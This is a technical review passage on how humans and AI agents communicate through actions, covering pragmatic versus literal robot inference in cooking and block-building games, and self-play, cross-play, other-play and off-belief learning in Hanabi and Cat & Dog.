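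Blokpoel and colleagues tested whether senders adjusted their signals to the kind of mistake the receiver had made. Senders paused significantly longer, by about 12% relative to the time spent on other squares, only when the receiver had got the location wrong but the direction right. When both were wrong, senders instead spent about 9% less time on the neighbouring square during a wiggle, which made it harder to mistake that square for the target. A simple rule such as "when the receiver picks the wrong square, pause longer" would have produced longer pauses after any mistake about location. The researchers concluded that senders had worked out why the receiver was confused.

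The evidence for this conclusion is fairly weak. Pauses also became about 7% longer after the double mistakes, and with so much variation, the difference between 7% and 12% could easily be chance. The change in wiggles is more persuasive because it fits the particular misunderstanding, but it comes from only 25 rounds.

Buidze, Yao and Gläscher (2025), in *Expectation violations as an effective alternative to complex mentalizing in novel communication*, tested whether a sender needs to reason about the receiver's thinking. Forty people played as receivers with several simulated senders. One sender used the surprise model, and another predicted how a receiver would compare its path with other paths it could have taken. Receivers found their goal 67% of the time with the surprise-based sender and 78% with the one that predicted their reasoning.

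The difference between the two senders was not statistically significant, and the researchers describe them as similarly effective. But a further test gave weak evidence that their performance differed, so the extra reasoning may well have helped. The surprise-based sender also relies on a fixed assumption about what receivers expect, though it doesn't work out what a particular receiver is thinking.

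Buidze and colleagues add that the surprise-based sender's messages were more like people's. But it used zigzags for 66% of its messages, while the human senders in the earlier study used them for 21–27%. Simulations fitted to individual players came closer to human behaviour.

The receiver's abilities may matter too. Markiewicz, Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *It Is Not All About You*, gave 175 pairs of strangers a game in which one player described symbols aloud and the other used a chart to tell the first player the right order to click them. Each participant also took a theory of mind test, in which they watched a film and answered questions about what the characters felt, thought and intended.

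Pairs made fewer mistakes when either partner scored higher on a theory-of-mind test. Together, the two scores explained 5.4% of the variation in mistakes. After adjusting for performance on a reasoning test, pairs with two high scorers clicked the symbols in the wrong order in 9.8% of rounds, compared with 14.0% for pairs with two low scorers. But theory-of-mind scores did not significantly predict how many rounds a pair completed correctly, partly because many rounds ended when time ran out.

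Markiewicz and colleagues found that both partners' abilities can be related to how well a pair communicates, but their results do not show that better theory of mind caused pairs to communicate better. People who do well on the film test may also be better at describing things, an ability the researchers did not measure. The players could also talk freely, so they never had to decide whether a movement was a message.

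### What the games leave out

In both movement games, players have little to do except communicate. The receiver in the Tacit Communication Game waits while the sender moves, whereas an uninformed cook has to keep working and may be looking away when the sender signals. The sender's movements in the games also have little practical purpose, so a strange one stands out more than it would in a busy kitchen, where many odd movements have practical causes.

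Mistakes in these games also do little harm, because a failed round only loses a few points or ends a winning run, and another begins seconds later. Pairs in the Embodied Communication Game played an average of nearly 200 rounds and saw all the colours after each round, so they could try a signal, learn whether it had worked and try again. Cooks who work together for only one shift may get only a few chances, and they may not find out that a colleague misunderstood until the wrong soup has been served.

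## When each partner reasons about the other

A cook making tomato soup who wants a colleague to know it may fetch a tomato before the onion. Once the colleague expects this, the cook's other choices become informative too. If the cook starts with an onion, a literal reader learns nothing, because both soups need one. A *pragmatic reader*, which interprets actions as chosen partly to inform it, will reason that a cook making tomato soup would have fetched a tomato first, so the soup is probably mushroom. The cook can anticipate this and start with the onion on purpose, and the colleague can allow for that in turn. This reasoning has no natural end, because each partner's best choice depends on a prediction of the other's.

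Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoided this regress by having an imaginary coordinator choose both policies, which assumes that the partners are perfectly rational and can coordinate before they start. Later researchers have tried to drop that assumption, either by looking for two policies that already fit each other or by stopping the reasoning after a few rounds.

### Two policies that fit each other

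Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, look for a *fixed point*, a pair of policies that another round of reasoning would leave unchanged. In their version of the assistance game, the human sees the robot's action $a^R$ before choosing $a^H$. The human is noisily rational:

$$\pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)}$$

Here $Q$ is the total reward that the pair can expect, given the robot's belief $b$. The robot knows that the human chooses this way, so it uses the same policy to update its belief:

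$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

It then takes whichever action has the highest expected $Q$ under the new belief. The value $Q$ in turn depends on what the robot will believe next:

$$Q = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[Q']$$

where $r$ is the reward for the current step and $Q'$ is the value of the pair's next actions, given the robot's new belief $b'$.

These equations are circular because the human's policy depends on $Q$, which depends on the robot's next belief, which depends on the human's policy. A program can still solve them by working backwards from the last turn, when a signal can't affect any later reward, so the human does what is best for the task. At each earlier turn, the program searches for a human policy and a belief update that are consistent with each other.

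Fisac and colleagues tried this in a simulated kitchen called ChefWorld. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toasted bread, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, toasted bread and spinach. Both partners can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast. In one example, the human wants soup, but the robot initially expects salad. On the second turn, the human does nothing. A literal robot still expects salad, but a pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it takes the wait as a sign that the human wants soup. The human acts the same way with both robots, but only the pragmatic one helps make soup.

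Malik and colleagues found a similar signal in their game of making sandwiches and tomato soup. In the best solution, a human who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich waits. Preparing bread or meat would get more done than waiting, but it wouldn't show the partner which dish the human wants, because both recipes use those ingredients.

Fisac and colleagues then compared success rates with four possible recipes, all equally likely at the start.

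| Human's rationality | Literal robot, human who ignores its inferences | Pragmatic robot, human who teaches |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The two columns differ in both the human and the robot, so they don't show which change mattered. Malik and colleagues separated the effects of the two changes in their own cooking game, again with four recipes. In the results below, each robot correctly assumes how noisy the human is, but may be wrong about whether the human is teaching.

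| Simulated human | Pragmatic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, teaches | 100% | 100% |
| Rational, works as if alone | 74% | 70% |
| Noisy, teaches | 97% | 75% |
| Noisy, works as if alone | 41% | 48% |

With a rational human, teaching accounted for the whole improvement, and it helped a literal robot as much as a pragmatic one. Pragmatic reading helped only when the human was both noisy and teaching. In the second row, the literal robot scored 4 points lower than the pragmatic one, even though a literal robot is by definition the best partner for someone who works as if alone, so differences of about that size may be due to chance.

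### Stopping after a few steps

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac end the regress by building a short ladder of models, each of which reasons only about the one before. The human moves first in each step. On the bottom rung is a human, H0, who works as if alone:

$$\pi^{H0}(a^H \mid s; \theta) \propto e^{\beta^H Q^{H0}(s, a^H; \theta)}$$

The literal robot, R1, assumes that it is watching H0. It updates its belief and then picks a response, usually but not always the best one:

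$$b^{R1}(\theta \mid a^H) \propto \pi^{H0}(a^H \mid s; \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

$$\pi^{R1}(a^R \mid s, b^{R1}, a^H) \propto \exp\left( \beta^R \sum_\theta b^{R1}(\theta \mid a^H)\, Q^O(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) \right)$$

$Q^O$ is what the two actions would be worth if the robot knew the goal from then on. The teaching human, H2, predicts how R1 would respond to each action and chooses accordingly:

$$Q^{H2}(s, b, a^H; \theta) = \sum_{a^R} \pi^{R1}(a^R \mid s, b^{R1}, a^H)\, Q^O(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

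$$\pi^{H2}(a^H \mid s, b; \theta) \propto e^{\beta^H Q^{H2}(s, b, a^H; \theta)}$$

Finally, the pragmatic robot, R3, assumes that it is watching H2:

$$b^{R3}(\theta \mid a^H) \propto \pi^{H2}(a^H \mid s, b; \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

### The last two blocks

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac illustrate the ladder with a building game. A human and a robot have placed two blocks and will each add one more, the human first. For shape A, both of the remaining blocks belong at the side. For shape B, one belongs at the side and the other on top, and it doesn't matter who places which. A correct block earns the pair 1 point and a wrong one loses 1:

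$$R_A = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -2 \end{bmatrix} \qquad R_B = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The rows are the human's choices, side and then top, and the columns are the robot's choices in the same order.

Suppose the human wants shape A, but the robot gives it a probability of only $b = 0.2$. The human places a block at the side. The literal robot reasons that someone who wanted A would certainly have done this, and that someone who wanted B would have done it half the time. Its new belief in A is

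$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - b)} = \frac{2b}{1 + b}$$

which is only 1/3 when $b = 0.2$. Placing its own block at the side would now earn an average of 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 points, and placing it on top would earn 1.33. It therefore places the block on top and completes shape B.

The human made no mistake and had no better signal to give. A block on top would have been wrong for A and would have convinced the robot that the goal was B. A more rational human wouldn't help, because $2b/(1+b)$ is already the limit for a perfectly rational one. Whenever $b$ is below 1/3, the literal robot builds B. This limit applies to a single move, and the game ends before the human can make another. If the same choice came up repeatedly, each block at the side would double the odds of A, and the belief would reach 1/2 after two moves and 2/3 after three.

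The teaching human takes the literal robot's errors into account. With $\beta^R = 1$, the literal robot would follow a side block with another side block 34% of the time, and a top block with another top block 12% of the time. The human's choices are then worth:

| Goal | Human places side block | Human places top block |
|---|---|---|
| Shape A | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Shape B | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A human who wants B now has a reason to prefer the top, since a top block rules out A for the literal robot. The pragmatic robot accounts for this, so it takes a side block to mean A and a top block to mean B. If the human is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain of the goal after one move, and the pair earn the full 2 points for either shape.

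That certainty depends heavily on the human's rationality, $\beta^H$. In the same example, the pragmatic robot's belief in A after a side block would be 0.95 at $\beta^H = 10$ and 0.71 at $\beta^H = 5$. At $\beta^H = 1$ it would be 0.31, and the robot would still build the wrong shape.

The signal also depends on the human expecting the literal robot to make occasional mistakes. If the human expected perfect responses, both choices would be worth 0 for shape A and 2 for shape B, so the human would have no reason to signal. As the expected mistakes become rarer, the difference in value between the choices shrinks. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac calculate that when $b$ is below 1/3, the human's rationality must then grow exponentially to keep the signal clear.

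### When one move is enough

The building game is an example of a more general theorem. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives perfectly rational partners an optimal pair of policies under two conditions:

- Every goal has its own signals, so an action that is best for H2 under one goal is never best under another.
- Signalling is free, so the pair can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the beginning.

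The proof is short because no pair of policies can earn more than a pair in which both partners know the goal. A program can check the conditions for a given situation in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions open to each partner.

The first condition can't hold if there are more goals than human actions. A cook with four possible actions cannot single out one of ten recipes in one move, and placing one block cannot identify one of $10^{400}$ Minecraft houses. If several goals share the same best signal, the robot can rule out the others but cannot tell which of those goals is the right one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave this case, and signals that build up over several moves, to future work. The second condition fails in the paperclip game, where a human with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 to make one of each. Teaching is still worthwhile there, but the theorem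 doesn't guarantee that the resulting policies are optimal.

The ladder also needs some difference between the actions to start from. Fisac and colleagues describe a human who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Either pairing of buttons with objects works if both partners use it, as with the routes that could carry a message about lava. Starting from a human who works alone doesn't determine the pairing, because neither button does anything useful by itself and the literal robot learns nothing from either. The partners would have to settle on an arbitrary code or rely on what seems natural to both of them.

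### What people do with a partner who is learning

Malik and colleagues tested in a pilot study whether real people would benefit from a pragmatic robot. Twelve people worked with two virtual robots, one pragmatic and one literal, on tasks with two to five possible recipes. Each pair had only two turns, so the person couldn't finish without the robot's help. The researchers told participants that the pragmatic robot was a "student" that expected them to teach it, and that the literal one was an "observer" that would learn by watching.

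Across all the tasks, the pragmatic robot's advantage in success rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). It was clear only with five recipes, where each person made one attempt with each robot. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the pragmatic robot, though the labels could have influenced them. Many participants said they behaved similarly with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible, so people may have been teaching the literal robot too.

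People also choose informative moves when nobody mentions teaching. In *Help me help you*, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 80 pairs play a game of moving coloured blocks between rooms. One player knew which of 48 goals the pair had to reach, and the other could move a block or pass. Many first moves brought the goal equally close but differed in how much they revealed about it. In one layout, moving a blue block fitted six possible goals, while moving the green block on top of another blue one fitted 12. Informed players' useful first moves ruled out more of the other goals than randomly chosen useful moves would have.

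Their partners were slow to act on this information and passed on more than 40% of their first turns. Waiting was reasonable, because even an informative move usually left several goals open. These results therefore support only part of the theory. They show that people make their actions informative, but not that their partners become sure of the goal after a single move.

### The case for a literal robot

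A robot designer doesn't know in advance whether a given person will teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which wrong assumption does more harm. Let $U$ be the expected reward of a pair. They prove that in any game with a shared reward,

$$U(\text{teaches}, \text{pragmatic}) \geq U(\text{teaches}, \text{literal}) \geq U(\text{alone}, \text{literal}) \geq U(\text{alone}, \text{pragmatic})$$

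where the first word describes the human and the second the robot. The pragmatic robot is the best response to a human who teaches, which gives the first inequality. The human who teaches does at least as well with a literal robot as one who works as if alone, which gives the second. And the literal robot is the best response to someone who works as if alone, which gives the third. It follows that mistaking a teacher for someone working alone is never worse than the opposite mistake.

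In the building game with $b = 0.2$ and perfectly rational choices, the four values are 2.0, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.2. The last value is low because a person who wants shape B but isn't trying to teach starts with a side block half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds shape A.

The designer chooses the robot but not the human, so the literal robot isn't always the better choice, despite the ranking. Which robot is better depends on how many people teach, which the theorem doesn't establish. In this game, the literal robot earns an average of 1.6 points whether or not the human teaches, and the pragmatic robot earns more if over half of people teach. If the robot started out 99% sure of shape B, however, about 98% of people would have to teach for the pragmatic robot to earn more.

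Milli and Dragan therefore turned to data from Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles, in which some people only did the task and others also showed an observer which colours were safe. Three colours could each be safe or dangerous, so there were eight possibilities, and the robots had to guess the right one from a person's path. Both robots used models from Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. The pragmatic robot assumed that the person was pursuing the reward

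$$r' = r + \kappa \left( b_{t+1}(\theta) - b_t(\theta) \right)$$

at each step. The second term is a bonus for raising a literal reader's belief in the truth, and κ sets how much the person cares about teaching.

With simulated teachers, the pragmatic robot guessed more accurately than the literal one, as expected. With real people who were trying to teach, it guessed slightly less accurately, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the data don't establish that literal reading is better with human teachers. Still, the advantage expected from the simulations did not appear, even though the researchers had matched the models to these same demonstrations. The pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot was with people who were teaching, which fits the theorem.

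One possible reason is that some people in the teaching group weren't teaching. Milli and Dragan found that the model of a teacher was the better fit for only 70% of the group. When they simulated a group with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points, to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one at 90%, so people must also have departed from the model in ways the mixture doesn't capture.

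Extra rounds of reasoning can make such departures more damaging. *Comparing Models of Associative Meaning* (2018) tested models of simple language games and found that a literal model matched people's answers much better than pragmatic models, which magnified small differences in probability that people might not notice. The same thing happens in the building game. Someone who wants shape B gains just 0.44 points by starting on top, but a pragmatic robot that expects perfect rationality treats this small preference as conclusive.

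### Better predictions and worse inferences

Giving the robot a more accurate model of people does not necessarily improve its inferences. Milli and Dragan tried a model that mixes teaching with working alone. It predicted the teachers' actions far better than a model of only teaching or only working alone, but the robot that used it inferred the safe colours no more accurately.

They use a small example to prove that a model can predict better and infer worse. In kitchen terms, suppose someone has recorded the first trip of nine cooks. Of three cooks making tomato soup, two fetched tomatoes and one fetched an onion. Of six making mushroom soup, four fetched mushrooms and two fetched onions. Two models agree about the tomato-soup cooks but not about the others:

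| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato-soup cook fetches tomatoes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Tomato-soup cook fetches an onion | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Mushroom-soup cook fetches mushrooms | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Mushroom-soup cook fetches an onion | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Model 1 matches the records exactly and makes them four times as probable as Model 2 does. To infer the soup, however, only the three onion trips matter, since the other trips give the answer away under either model. If the observer starts out thinking that the soups are equally likely, Model 1 gives each soup a probability of 1/2 after an onion. Model 2 gives mushroom soup 2/3, which is closer to the truth, because two of the three onions went into mushroom soup. The probability assigned to the correct soup on all three trips is (1/2)³ = 0.125 under Model 1 and (1/3)(2/3)² ≈ 0.148 under Model 2. (Milli and Dragan print an extra factor of 2/3 in the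 second product, but the corrected figure supports their claim.)

The example works because the observer has a second false belief. Six of the nine orders were for mushroom soup, so the soups were not equally likely. An observer who knew this and used Model 1 would give mushroom soup a probability of 2/3 after an onion. An observer who used Model 2 and thought the soups were equally likely would reach the same answer only because the two errors happen to cancel. Still, no real model of people is exact, and Bayes' rule uses only the relative probabilities of an action under different goals. A model can therefore get better at predicting many uninformative actions while getting worse at predicting the few that distinguish one goal from another.

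Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how bad this can get. In tasks with continuous actions, they prove that a tiny error in the model can lead to an enormous error in the inferred reward. Their proof makes the person deviate from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely in practice. Under a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, they obtain a reassuring bound:

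$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2 \right] \leq \frac{2}{c}\, \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde{\pi}) \right]$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred reward. On the right, $D_{KL}$ measures how far the assumed policy $\tilde{\pi}$ is from the person's real policy $\pi^*$, and $c$ comes from the smoothness condition. A better model therefore lowers the upper limit on the expected error. Milli and Dragan's result is compatible with this, because the actual error can rise while staying below a falling limit. Hong and colleagues work out the bound for two specific biases, short-sightedness and mistaken beliefs about how the world responds, so it remains unclear how well the reassurance applies to people who are teaching.

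### Whether more control answers the objection

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give a different reason to prefer the pragmatic robot: it leaves the human more control. In *One Step to Alignment* (2026), a thesis on the same result, Lazarski calls such a robot "corrigible by design", meaning it responds to correction. In the building game with $b = 0.2$, someone who wants shape A cannot get it from a literal robot that always takes the action it thinks best. With the pragmatic robot, one block is enough, however sure the robot was that the person wanted shape B.

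Average scores can hide this advantage. When shape A is rarely the goal, a robot that never builds it can still score well, but the few people who want it have no way to make themselves understood. A designer might accept a somewhat lower average so that every goal can be achieved.

But the argument assumes that the human is teaching. Milli and Dragan agree that the pragmatic robot is best in that case, and their objection concerns people who aren't teaching. If someone wants shape B and puts the first block at the side without thinking, the literal robot would build B, but the pragmatic robot would treat the block as a correction and build A. People gain control over the pragmatic robot only if they know how it will interpret them, and those who don't know may redirect it by accident.

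Lazarski and Fernández Fisac support their case with proofs and calculations but no new data from people. With $b = 0.2$, and assuming that people who want shape A always start at the side, the pragmatic robot earns more on average only if people who want shape B start there less than a quarter of the time. If the robot begins 99% sure of B, the limit is about 1%. How often people who want B start at the side would be fairly easy to measure, and without that figure a designer can't tell whether the pragmatic robot would correct more mistakes than it caused.

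Some evidence suggests that people can learn to work with a pragmatic reader when they see how it interprets them. Pu, Ellis and colleagues (*Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, 2020) asked 48 people to get two programs to reproduce patterns by placing a few example symbols on a grid. After each symbol, the program displayed its current guess. People needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic program than with the literal one, and 77% found it easier to work with. Several found that they could mark the corners of a pattern and the pragmatic program would infer its size, whereas the literal program needed extra symbols to show where the pattern ended.

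These symbols served only to inform the program, so nobody could send one by accident while doing something else. The display also let people notice a misunderstanding and correct it right away. The demonstrators in the tile experiment had no such feedback, and in the building game the human doesn't learn how the robot interpreted the first block until the robot places the last one.

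## Codes learned in joint training and why strangers misread them

Partners who practise together get constant feedback on whether they have understood each other, because a misread signal lowers their shared reward. Computer agents can practise for millions of games, usually in *self-play*, where they train with the same partners they will have afterwards. The learning algorithm makes behaviour that led to a high reward more likely. Self-play can turn almost any action into a message, but another team training on the same game may give that action a different meaning.

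### How a chance habit becomes a code

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) introduced the Cat & Dog game in *Off-Belief Learning*, and a simplified version shows how a code starts. Alice's only choice is whether to switch on the light. Bob has to guess whether the animal is a cat or a dog, which are equally likely. The pair wins 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong.

At first both act almost, but not exactly, at random. Suppose Alice switches on the light in 52% of games with a cat and 50% of games with a dog. When the light is on, the chance of a cat is 0.52/1.02, or about 51%, so guessing "cat" earns an average of 0.2 points and guessing "dog" loses 0.2. Over many games the algorithm adjusts to this small difference, and Bob starts to guess "cat" more often when the light is on.

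Alice now has a reason to use the light. Suppose Bob guesses "cat" 60% of the time when it is on and 50% when it is off. If Alice sees a cat, switching on the light earns an average of 2 points and leaving it off earns an average of 0. If she sees a dog, switching it on loses an average of 2. She therefore learns to use it only for cats, which makes the light better evidence and gives Bob more reason to rely on it. In the end they earn 10 points in every game.

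Let $d$ be the chance that Alice switches on the light for a cat minus the chance that she does so for a dog. Let $e$ be the chance that Bob guesses "cat" when the light is on minus the chance that he does so when it is off. Their average score is

$$J = 10\,d\,e$$

Alice gains from increasing $d$ only to the extent that $e$ is above zero, and Bob gains from increasing $e$ only to the extent that $d$ is above zero, so each habit reinforces the other. The score is also 10 when $d$ and $e$ are both −1, with the light meaning "dog". If Alice's first accidental habit had favoured dogs, the pair could just as easily have settled on that code. Hu and colleagues likewise attribute self-play conventions to each agent adapting to its partner's random biases.

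The same thing can happen to an ordinary task action. A cook who knows the order might, by chance, leave an onion on the middle counter slightly more often when the order is for mushroom soup. If the other cook starts to fetch mushrooms on seeing the onion, the pair serve those orders sooner, and the first cook's habit gets stronger. The habit can survive even if it wastes a few steps, as long as the other cook's better guesses save more.

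### Methods that build codes deliberately

In bigger games, codes are harder to establish. An agent has to vary its actions to find out which ones work, but its partner can decode them only if they follow a consistent rule. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that resolves this conflict with an imaginary coordinator like the one in assistance games. At each turn, the coordinator randomly draws a rule that gives an action for everything the acting player might have seen. The agents share a random seed, so they all draw the same rule. This lets them try different rules while every action still has a definite meaning.

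When the others see action $u$, they update their belief about the acting player's private information $f$:

$$P(f \mid u) \propto \mathbb{1}[\hat{\pi}(f) = u]\, P(f)$$

Here $\hat{\pi}$ is the current rule, and the bracketed term is 1 if the rule gives $u$ for $f$ and 0 otherwise. They therefore eliminate every possibility that would have led to a different action.

Foerster and colleagues first tried this method in a small game where two players each hold one of two cards. The second player sees the first player's action but not their card, and the pair can get the top score only if that action reveals the card. The method beat ordinary reinforcement learning. They then tried it on Hanabi, a card game in which players see every hand but their own, so each player is the informed partner about the other's hand and the uninformed partner about their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours,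 numbered from 1 to 5, and the players must together play each colour in order, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a shared token to point out all of the partner's cards of one colour or number. Three wrong plays end the game.

With two players, the method averaged 24.17 points, a record for a learning program at the time. The agents had learned that a hint of "red" or "yellow" meant "play your newest card", and the partner did so on its next move over 80% of the time. Nothing in the rules connects red or yellow with the newest card, so a newcomer would have no way to guess this code. Sometimes an agent tried to play a card that didn't fit, giving up one of the team's three lives to signal its partner. Foerster and colleagues estimate that conventions supplied about 40% of the information the agents had about their cards.

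In *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built the code into the design. Their implicit channel protocol reserves "scouting actions", such as hints in Hanabi, which gather information but otherwise hardly change the game. A shared table pairs each of these actions with a message. The table can be random from the start, or the agents can first practise with a real message channel and then switch to the table. In either case, they learn which message to send and when, then look up the matching action.

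In one test game, each of three agents sees the others' digits but not its own, and can reveal one segment of another agent's digit, as on a calculator display. Agents with a random table finished in an average of 8.6 steps, and those without one took about 12.4. In another game, four agents search a grid for goals that only the others can see, and agents with the table scored 2.17 times as much on average as those without it. In four-player Hanabi, the best version averaged 24.91 points, though Wang, Chen and colleagues report only the best of several training runs.

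In that version, the sender can tell three partners different things with one hint. Suppose the partners need the numbers 3, 5 and 6, on a scale from 0 to 7. The sender adds these to get 14, divides by 8 and signals the remainder, 6. The first partner sees the other two players' cards and works out that they need 5 and 6. Subtracting both from the signal gives −5, which is the same as 3 when counting in eights. The other two find their own numbers the same way. This only works if everyone has the same table, just as Foerster and colleagues' method only works if everyone has the same random seed.

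### Cat & Dog with a stranger

To find out how much agents depend on conventions, researchers compare their self-play score with their *cross-play* score, which they get by swapping partners between training runs. For two separately trained teams, A and B, the cross-play score is

$$XP(A, B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[ J(A_1, B_2) + J(B_1, A_2) \right]$$

where $A_1$ is the Alice from team A, $B_2$ is the Bob from team B, and so on.

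Hu and colleagues trained ten teams on the full Cat & Dog game, in which Alice can also give up 5 points to remove the wall or take 1 point for quitting, and Bob can take half a point for declining to guess. After self-play, about half of the combinations of Alice and Bob earned 10 points and the rest lost 10, so the average was close to 0.

Suppose Bob reads the light correctly with probability $r$. Signalling is then worth

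$$10r - 10(1 - r) = 20r - 10$$

Removing the wall earns 10 − 5 = 5, so signalling is better only if $r$ is above 0.75. More generally, if a right guess gains $G$, a wrong one loses $L$ and removing the wall costs $c$, the threshold is

$$r > 1 - \frac{c}{G + L}$$

If removing the wall meant losing only 3 points, Bob would have to be right more than 85% of the time. If it meant losing 8 points, 60% would be enough.

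A code can be common and still fail this test. If a share $q$ of all teams use "on" for cat and the rest use it for dog, an Alice and a Bob picked at random understand each other with probability $q^2 + (1 - q)^2$. This exceeds 0.75 only when more than about 85% of teams use the same code. If Alice knew which code was more common, she could use that one, and it would be enough for 75% of teams to share it, but self-play gives her no information about other teams.

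Bob should guess only if he is more than 52.5% sure of the animal, since otherwise he scores more by declining. If he considers both codes equally likely, he will therefore decline, and the signal will be worth half a point, less than Alice would get by quitting. Strangers do best by removing the wall, though Hayler and colleagues found that language models often fail to do so. Self-play also discourages this, because partners who train together can earn twice as much with the light.

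Hanabi codes work even worse between strangers. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tested 12 agents trained in separate runs of the Simplified Action Decoder, a self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own partners and 2.52 with partners from other runs. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

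Language models may lose less when they change partners. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) teamed one copy of Grok 3 Mini with copies of o4-mini. The mixed teams scored between the averages for teams made up only of Grok 3 Mini (14.9 points) and only of o4-mini (11.3). The evidence is preliminary, and neither model scored close to agents trained on the game.

### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' 2020 paper also proposes a remedy, *other-play*, which makes training partners disagree about arbitrary labels. It starts from the game's symmetries, the ways of relabelling the game that change nothing about how it works. In Hanabi, for example, the colours are interchangeable. Other-play looks for the policies with the best average score when one partner's policy goes through a random relabelling $\phi$ from the set of symmetries $\Phi$:

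$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[ J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)) \right]$$

In Cat & Dog, the program swaps "cat" and "dog" for Bob in half of the training games, both in what he sees and in what his guesses mean. A code in which "on" means cat then earns 10 points in half of the games and loses 10 in the other half, averaging 0. Removing the wall still earns 5 points every time, because Bob names the animal with the same label he sees. Training therefore leads Alice to remove the wall.

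A game with ten levers shows how other-play differs from self-play. Two players earn 1 point if they both pull the same one of nine levers, or 0.9 points if they both pull the tenth. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, but strangers who each pick one of those at random will match only one time in nine on average. Agents trained by other-play choose the tenth lever because it is the only one that strangers can distinguish from the others.

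In the kitchen, other-play would remove the onion code but keep the more natural signals. If the program swaps tomatoes and mushrooms for one cook, it also swaps them in the recipes, so an ingredient in the other cook's hand still shows which soup to expect. An onion on the counter has no such link with either soup, so it would indicate the wrong soup half the time.

In Hanabi, relabelling the colours raised the average cross-play score of the Simplified Action Decoder from 2.52 to 15.32. For agents also trained to predict which of their cards were playable, the average rose from 17.65 to 22.07. Self-play scores hardly changed.

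Some codes survive other-play, however. One agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the program shuffles the colours. Other-play also needs a list of the symmetries in advance, and by ruling out arbitrary choices, it can leave partners with no way to choose. Benintendi and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two agents must privately pick the same card out of five. If the cards are interchangeable and neither agent can see what the other is considering, they will match only one time in five, while a self-play pair can agree on green.

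Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game of Hanabi with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The same self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random training seed, so an agent can score well with others trained the same way and still be hard for people to understand.

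Most studies of cross-play vary only the seed, so they don't test whether separate programmers would get compatible agents from the same method. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by training other-play agents with 11 versions of the code for Yokai, another cooperative card game. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 points together, compared with 4.89 for agents from the same version. The programmers would still have to agree to use other-play.

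### Off-belief learning

*Off-belief learning*, from Hu and colleagues' 2021 paper, needs no list of symmetries. It instead controls what agents may read into each other's past actions. Each agent forms its belief as if everyone had been following a fixed reference policy, $\pi_0$, and plans ahead as if everyone will follow the new policy, $\pi_1$. The value of action $a$ to agent $i$ is

$$Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\left[ R(s, a) + V^{\pi_1}(\tau') \right]$$

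where $\tau^i$ is what the agent has seen and done, and $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}$ is its belief about the full history $\tau$ if the past actions came from $\pi_0$. $R$ is the immediate reward, and $V^{\pi_1}$ is the reward to expect from the next history, $\tau'$, if everyone then follows $\pi_1$. The new policy favours actions with higher values:

$$\pi_1(a \mid \tau^i) \propto e^{Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i)/T}$$

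The temperature $T$ sets how random the choice is. Hu and colleagues prove that each combination of $\pi_0$ and $T$ leads to exactly one $\pi_1$, so separate training runs should arrive at the same policy.

The usual reference policy is completely random. In Cat & Dog, a random Alice switches on the light equally often for cats and dogs, so Bob still considers the two equally likely when he sees the light, and he declines to guess. Alice can foresee this, which makes the light worth half a point to her. Quitting is worth 1 and removing the wall is worth 5, so she removes the wall. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, agents from every run removed the wall and earned 5 points with every partner.

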